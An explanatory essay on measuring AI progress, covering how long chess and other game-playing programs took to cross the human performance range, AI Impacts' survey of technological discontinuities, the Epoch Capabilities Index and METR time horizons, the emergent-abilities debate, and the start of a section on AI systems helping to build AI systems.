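In 1951 Turing published a program that could play a full game of chess, but he had worked it out on paper. The first complete program to run on a computer was Alex Bernstein's in 1957. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), the computer weighed 9.7 tons and took eight minutes per move. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years from Bernstein's program, which played like a beginner, to Rybka 1.2, which played better than the best human.

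The start date is the less certain of the two. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced diagram puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before Turing had published anything that could play a full game. The Internet Chess Club says that programs such as MacHack could beat human beginners by 1967. If machines entered the human range then, they took about 39 years to cross it.

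The end date is also debatable. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman chess to this match, while AI Impacts' page on crossing times dates it to Rybka in 2006. The later date is easier to defend. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. When two equally strong players have three decisive games, a given player wins at least two of them half the time. The match showed that a machine could compete with the champion, but it was far too short to show that the machine was better.

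Hardware explains much of the nine-year gap. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, whereas the Swedish testers used ordinary machines. The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* credits a program called Shredder 9 with passing human level in 2005. According to the post, the 1984 leader ran at 4 MHz and Shredder at 1,200 MHz. For roughly a decade, whether machines played better chess than people depended on the machine.

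Machines have since far surpassed the best human. The best program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 2 points in 100 games against it, which might mean four draws and 96 losses. A player rated 2206, a little below expert level, would do equally badly against Carlsen. The machines' lead over the best human is about a third of the human range from novice to champion. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, writes that the chess app on his phone can play at grandmaster level.

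Chess is a finite game with a perfect way to play, so ratings must have some ceiling, but nobody knows what rating perfect play would earn. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, August 2026) still treated 4000 as an open question. Top players learn from machines (Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero), so AI Impacts suspects that the human record would be lower without them.

### Whether there was a jump at the human level

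If machines had jumped at the human level, ratings should have risen unusually fast around 1997 or 2006. AI Impacts compared the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 with a straight-line trend and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend. The only irregularity it noted was a four-year jump in 2008, when the best program was already superhuman. That year Deep Rybka 3 became the top program, and the Swedish testers moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory. Rating lists that had kept their hardware also jumped, so the new software accounted for part of the gain. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which suggests how much the hardware contributed.

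The ratings in the table support the same conclusion. The best program gained about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, while it was still catching up with people. After machines passed the best human, progress slowed slightly, to about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

The Swedish list omits Deep Blue, so it might hide a jump. If the top rating had risen in a straight line from 1984 to 2006, the best listed program in 1997 would have been rated about 2380. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost, so if Deep Blue was about as strong as he was, it was about 415 points above that line. That is about seven years of progress at 58 points a year, which is still under the ten-year threshold. Deep Blue also ran on a supercomputer that ordinary players could not buy.

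There was little reason to expect a jump at 2851 or 2882. These are ratings that certain people happened to reach, and nothing in the rules of chess or in how a program searches changes when the program reaches them.

### Why other tasks took more or less time

AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for several other tasks.

| Task | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
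| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the best human, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | about 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of endpoints. ImageNet is a large collection of pictures that programs sort into categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measures the time from when a program matches a person untrained in the categories to when one matches a trained person. This excludes the more than 14 years that programs took to reach the untrained level. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. According to AI Impacts'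 *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first automated systems were already just below expert level, so the ten years measured cover only the last part of the range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) stops at high professional play in the strategy video game, not at the best player. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum post about a similar project, reports that researchers test some programs only against experts, which leaves no way to compare them with beginners or average people.

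Even the dates for board games are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. Part of the evidence that it played reasonably well is a story that IBM's share price rose 15 points after shareholders saw it. At the other end, the program Chinook took the world title in 1994 without ever beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after they had drawn six games.

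The date for Go depends on an inference. In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October its developers had a new version that won 89 games out of 100 against the one he had played. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that the new version was better than Ke Jie unless he would have beaten the old one at least 89 per cent of the time. A player that strong would lose all three games only about once in 750 matches, so her conclusion is fairly safe.

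When the endpoints do match, the crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the speed of progress. That speed depends on money and hardware as well as ideas. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data come from very different machines, from laptops with two processor cores at an event in November 2014 to the 1,202 processors that AlphaGo used in October 2015. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2200 on the smallest hardware its developers tried to more than 3000 on the largest, roughly the gap between a good amateur and a professional. Someone who compared only the winning programs of 2014 and 2015 could easily credit a new method with gains that came partly from more hardware.

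Draughts also shows how progress can reach a limit. In 2007, 13 years after machines matched the best human, researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the opening position. A program that never loses can't improve on that result against a perfect opponent, although it could still get better at beating people who make mistakes.

### How wide the human range is

Crossing times of several decades conflict with a well-known picture of intelligence from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, he writes, people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, with the two humans almost at the same point, and continues a long way to the right. He reasons that both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum,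 so the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". When he showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

If machines move along Yudkowsky's line at a steady speed, they will spend a long time below the village idiot and then pass everyone from him to Einstein almost at once. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, explains that a wide range of human intelligence leaves more time between machines capable enough to affect the economy and machines capable enough to threaten humanity.

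AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents the case that human ability varies widely. On most tasks, some people can do almost nothing, some are champions, and others fall everywhere in between. In one year of the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. These comparisons leave out most of humanity, since Putnam entrants and laboratory researchers are already well above average at such things. AI Impacts also cites how slowly machines passed through the human range in chess, Go and draughts, and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where they took two or three years just to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in 2011.

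Yudkowsky's and AI Impacts' claims about the human range can both be true, because Yudkowsky compares brain designs while AI Impacts mostly compares performance. A small difference in design can make a huge difference to performance. A car with a blocked fuel line is almost identical to a working car, but it can't move. AI Impacts makes the same point about runners, whose bodies are nearly alike even though the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of a mediocre runner's time.

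Neither distance is much help in predicting how long engineers will take to build a machine that crosses the range. AI Impacts concedes this limitation of its evidence. The blocked fuel line doesn't show that the working car would be easy to improve. Similarly, every generation of people carries new harmful mutations, so some people will think less well than others no matter how hard it is to design a better brain.

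The crossing times are more direct evidence, because they measure how long engineers took to get through the human range, and for board games they clearly favour slow progress. AI Impacts warns that other tasks may differ. People's chess scores reflect years of training as well as natural ability, which may widen the human range. Yudkowsky's line is also open to Kelly's objection that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially without such a scale.

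Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long machines would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that it had taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. That is slower than many readers inferred from his picture, but much faster than the 49 years it took in chess.

### How often other technologies have jumped

Chess is only one case, so AI Impacts also looked for jumps across the history of technology. It collected about ninety suggestions from a Facebook post, a question on Quora, personal contacts and a reward it offered on its website. The researchers then looked for measures that might show each suspected jump, and for enough data to plot them. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21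 areas.

AI Impacts expressed each jump as a number of years of progress at the previous rate. To estimate that rate for each data point, the researchers chose the part of the earlier record that seemed to describe the current trend and averaged the yearly progress over it. If progress sped up, they adopted the faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. They did not measure a jump at any point with fewer than two earlier points, since a trend needs at least two.

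This procedure found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of a century or more. Many of these mean little, because a new point will often land far from a line through sparse or noisy data. One of the researchers therefore judged which jumps were clear departures from an established trend, and the project calls these "robust". Fourteen robust jumps were larger than a century. They came from ten events, since one event can affect several measures.

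| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Highest altitude | 227 |
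| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains several of these jumps by thresholds. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping, at roughly four times the liners' record speed. Aeroplanes had matched the liners' speed years earlier, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first non-stop crossing therefore added more than a decade of steady improvement in aeroplanes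 to the record all at once.

The missile is a stricter example. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. Grace points out that someone following rockets as well as aeroplanes could have predicted both the jump and its rough date.

Other causes were specific to a single jump. Over a thousand years, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight, and then nuclear weapons multiplied the figure by more than 2,000. That jump happened because physicists had recently discovered a new source of energy, the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on using it, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because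 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing along something like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens as it approaches a particular date. Measured against that curve, the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. A forecaster who expects a straight line will mistake this kind of acceleration for a jump. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola.

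Several famous inventions caused no jump on the measures AI Impacts tried. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling because of an earlier treatment. In 2012 AlexNet, the program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in the ImageNet contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that no other team had got below 25 per cent, but that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend. The trend was only two years old, so this is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

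Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, counting the doubtful ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Engineers can build an enormous ship if they accept a financial loss, but they can't improve its overall performance so easily. A chess rating measures a program's overall performance at winning games, so a smooth record is less surprising for chess than for ship size.

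### The limits of the sample

The researchers looked specifically for jumps, so the 38 trends are not a fair sample of technology. About a third of them contain a large robust jump, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends. That limit is uncertain because some records were too short to include every jump. The researchers also left about fifty suggested cases uninvestigated or unfinished. Much of the data is unreliable, and Grace expects more work to change the list of ten events by one or two, and probably by no more than three.

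Only two of the trends, chess and image labelling, concern AI. The finished study omits Go, although an AI Impacts research proposal quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* called it a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware.

The single example of chess proves that machines can pass the human level without a jump, but it is much weaker evidence that AI progress will be smooth in general. On average, the trends in the study had one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the 34 years of chess ratings that AI Impacts checked would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of containing one. Almost any trend in the study would probably have looked smooth over 34 years, including several that later jumped.

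Gradual progress can also give way to a sudden jump that earlier data gave no sign of. Ocean liner speeds had improved gradually for eighty years by 1918, and nothing in that record pointed to the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919. Something similar could happen in AI if a new method improved unnoticed until it overtook the current one, or if AI systems that could do all but the last step of a job became able to do that step too. Machines that design better machines might also cause a jump, but the chess record can't test this because people wrote Deep Blue and Rybka.

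Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in an AI measure is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Whether any recent language model has produced such a jump depends on how one combines its scores.

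## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a single scale for current models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to give today's AI models something like a chess rating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Chess programs can share one rating because they all play the same game, but AI models take dozens of different benchmarks, and two models often have few in common. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

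### How the index works

The method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, which Epoch AI wrote with two researchers from Google DeepMind. Each model gets an ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

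This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The curve flattens near 100 per cent well above that point and near zero well below it.

The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* gives figures for predicting a model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the post's simplified version of the index, a score of 50 per cent corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95 per cent to an ECI of 176, so D is 161.6. The formula gives 95 per cent when α(C − D) is 2.94, which makes α 2.94/(176 − 161.6), or 0.204. A model with an ECI of 167 is 5.4 points above the difficulty, so its predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.204 × 5.4)), or 75 per cent.

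Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing them. The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

The index can compare two models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link them. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one, and neither has been tested on the other's benchmark. A third model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

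The choice of benchmarks affects the index, even though nobody sets their weights by hand. Epoch AI admits that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information. It also thinks its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### What a point means

The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, because the predictions would stay the same if 10 were added to every ability and difficulty, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, ratios between scores have no meaning, so a model at 150 is not 1.5 times as capable as one at 100.

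In theory, Epoch says, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a different one could stretch one part of the scale relative to another. Unlike a 400-point Elo lead, a 10-point lead on the index also has no fixed meaning in terms of results, because each benchmark has its own slope.

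When Epoch launched the index, an increase of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On a set of FrontierMath problems, a gap of about 3 points corresponded to more than double the score: GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, solved 8 per cent of the problems, while GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142.0, solved 19 per cent.

The index ranks models and, on Epoch's assumptions, measures how far apart they are. Epoch doesn't place people on the scale, so no score marks the human level, and the scale has no maximum.

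### The record since GPT-4

Epoch's published figures for four leading models are as follows.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent acceleration in the last column depends too much on a few release dates to be good evidence that progress is still speeding up. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months earlier with the same score, the last two rates would have been 15 and 14. Epoch's fits to all the record-setting models are better evidence, and they give about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025 and about 14 a year from September 2024 to September 2026. By that measure, progress has been roughly steady for two years.

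The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is reasonable but not conclusive. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted two straight lines that meet at the date giving the best fit, which was April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. But when Epoch AI tried the method on artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected one in 38 per cent of cases on average. The earlier slope also depends partly on one model, GPT-4, which had what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run" at the top of the index, during which the record did not rise.

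METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, which seems to confirm the finding, but the y-axis essay argues that both measures could share the same distortion because people design benchmarks with the current models in mind. Still, the new reasoning models could plausibly have caused a real acceleration, and they set every record the paper found after October 2024. The acceleration is not a jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for, since Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 equals only about two years of progress at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

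By mid-November 2026 the best score on Epoch's site had reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B*, an entry for an older model that lists the record for comparison. This is six points higher than in September, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, which can change a model's score even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch has also changed the fitting method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version that estimates how probable different values are, which gives better-justified error ranges.

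The new method has its own weakness, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). An S-curve never reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability unless someone trims it first. Trimming it to 99.9 per cent instead of 99 would add about 11 points to the ability implied by a benchmark with the slope calculated above. The index averages over many benchmarks, so the effect on any one model should be much smaller, but it will grow as models score 100 per cent on more of them.

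### One more year

At 14 to 16 points a year, a straight line from Astra's 167 reaches 181 to 183 in September 2027. If 5 points are still worth one doubling, that is about three doublings of the time horizon. The forecast relies on several assumptions:

- Computing power for training keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that if it stopped, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 of the paper's units a year, or roughly 7 ECI points. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 2 to 12 points.
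- No new method changes the slope. A forecast made in September 2024 would have come out slightly too low, because reasoning models were about to arrive.
- AI systems' own contribution to AI research doesn't change the pace.
- Researchers keep producing benchmarks that are hard enough to separate the best models.
- The fitting method stays the same, or Epoch recalculates the old scores whenever it changes.

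The index has risen in a fairly straight line for two years, so extending the line by one more year is a modest extrapolation. But even if the model scores 182 as forecast, that would not show whether it thinks better than people, because the scale has no human score for comparison.

### Progress measured in working time

METR's time horizon does compare models with people. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

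A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it isn't as good as an employee over two working days. Its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is shorter.

The Rosetta Stone paper found that ability scores predict METR's results well, with an R² of 0.85. (An R² of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average.) The fitted relationship is:

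horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's ability in the paper's own units is 2.65, so the formula gives e^5.2, or about 181 minutes, fairly close to METR's 214. The best model's ability rose by 0.55 units a year, by the paper's estimate. Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The index works like a logarithmic scale of the horizon, so its straight-line rise corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

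METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best models. It rated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished in early 2026, at "at least 16 hours" and considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve that METR assumes. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate because METR has to find skilled people and time them for days or weeks.

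One way around this is to estimate the horizon from an index. Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has published its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked for METR and Epoch, uses those values to predict horizons.

The same method gives a rough time horizon for Astra. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24.2 points while the horizon doubled about six times, so each doubling corresponded to about 4 points, slightly fewer than Epoch's 5. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. At 4 to 5 points per doubling, its horizon would be between 38 and 68 hours, or one to two weeks of skilled work. This is a guess, because it assumes that a relationship fitted to tasks of a few hours holds for tasks of a week, where METR's own data run out.

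### FrontierMath reaches its ceiling

Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems across all tiers, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so no model could have scored close to 100 per cent on the original set. The corrections may explain part of the rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, but they can't explain most of it.

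Astra also did much better than the 75 per cent predicted for a model with an ECI of 167. Perhaps the corrected set is easier, or Astra is better at mathematics than at the other things the index covers, or the simplified curve is inaccurate. A single score near the ceiling can't distinguish between these explanations. In the example in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 per cent determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 per cent determines it only to within 4 points, because the curve is so flat near the top that a large difference in ability changes the score very little.

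Saturation also doesn't show that the model has passed every mathematician, because Tier 4 is a fixed list of problems with known answers.

The index still works when any one benchmark saturates, as long as harder ones replace it. Saturated benchmarks remain useful for comparing older models, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch includes several, which extend the index back to earlier models. Until some model does well on a new benchmark, all its scores are near the bottom of the curve, which Epoch thinks probably makes the benchmark look harder than it is.

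### Whether the scores support one scale

A single scale makes sense if models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, the pattern from which psychologists infer *g*. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed more than 1,200 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in their scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that one component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in a different collection of models, and three explained about 97 per cent. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, preferred three separate factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

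These correlations are stronger than most between people's abilities, but they arise because newer and larger models have had more computing power and data, which help with almost everything. Like the overall car rating in Pinker's comparison, the factor is useful for ranking but doesn't show that a single faculty produces the scores. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of one another, so the 1,200 models provide far fewer than 1,200 independent cases.

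The general factor works well for ranking models. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the single ability score predicted results with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch had found a similar second dimension in the benchmark scores, which he named "Claudiness" because it describes models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

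### How uneven the abilities are

The single scale works much less well when it includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, an outside group, tried adding them at nine levels, from an average person to a committee of experts. Its post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains why this failed. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to random guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty can fit both groups, the same problem as in the earlier example with invented scores for arithmetic and jokes.

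The group therefore used four scales. One of them covers old question-and-answer tests that nobody has run on recent models. The results on the other three, as of August 2026, were:

| Scale | Best models compared with people | When the trend overtakes a higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human level | Already has |
| Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled generalist | Committee of experts, mid-2027 |
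| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Top performers, mid-2028 |

In the top row, experts scored 43 per cent on a benchmark of weapons-related chemistry questions and the best model scored 81 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because every model since 2023 is above the human levels on this scale. The group takes this as a sign that the questions reward wide recall more than the ability to do science.

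The dates are uncertain. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and the fit converged only after the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models are still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The evidence for several dimensions is stronger than the evidence for any of the dates, because four scales predicted held-out scores much better than one scale did.

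*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives a more detailed profile. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper tests ten abilities drawn from a standard theory of human abilities and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
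| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as many points as GPT-4 on every row, so it dominates the older model on this list. Its comparison with people is much harder to summarise. GPT-5 was already at the level of an educated adult in reading, writing and mathematics, but it had no lasting memory of anything it learned after training. With equal weights, it scores 57 per cent of AGI. Someone who judges a mind by its weakest part would give both models zero.

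The standard in that table is also low compared with "superhuman". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in a year when the best models could solve only a few Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its profile may not describe Astra, but some of the unevenness remained in 2026. In July, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and reported that they struggle to. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claimed that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which fits the scores better than "jagged" or "AGI" alone.

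### The dispute over emergent abilities

The way people score a test can also make steady progress look like a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, got almost every sum wrong, but accuracy rose sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Nobody could have predicted this rise from the flat trend before it, which worried people who wanted warning of dangerous abilities.

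Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose that larger models get steadily better at each digit and that errors in different digits are independent.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
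|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole five-digit answer right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| Whole ten-digit answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The top row rises gradually, while the bottom row stays near zero for half the table and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise in arithmetic scores became smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both harsh or all-or-nothing. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

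This shows that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the underlying ability, though the jump can still matter. A bank has no use for a program that gets nine digits out of ten right, so all-or-nothing scoring suits its needs, and a fairly small improvement can take a program from useless to reliable. Partial credit would still have given the bank some warning of that change.

Later work found that the scoring rule only partly explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

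Such thresholds may be more predictable than they first seemed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a particular task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. By tracking how the threshold moved with the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether ordinary models built with up to about four times as much computing power would have the ability.

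## AI systems that help build AI systems

Extending Epoch's index by another year meant assuming that AI systems' own contribution to AI research won't change the pace. People who predict a sudden break usually reject that assumption, because they expect better machines to speed up the making of even better ones. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so progress speeds up only if the machines' help outweighs the rising difficulty of the work. Suppose a new model makes researchers 10 per cent more productive. The next improvement will take less time than the last one if it requires 5 per cent more work, but more time if it requires 20 per cent more.

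This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but definitions vary so much that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. A July note from METR (2026) lists several definitions. Some people apply the term whenever a model's abilities help to develop the next model, which already happens at AI companies, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "full" recursive self-improvement as systems building their successors entirely on their own. Even that doesn't guarantee acceleration, since each system could take longer to build its successor than the previous system did.

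### A growth equation

A simple equation describes the race between better tools and harder problems:

dC/dt = k × C^r

- C is the system's capability.
- dC/dt is the rate at which capability improves.
- k sets the starting speed.
- r is the strength of the feedback once rising difficulty is taken into account.

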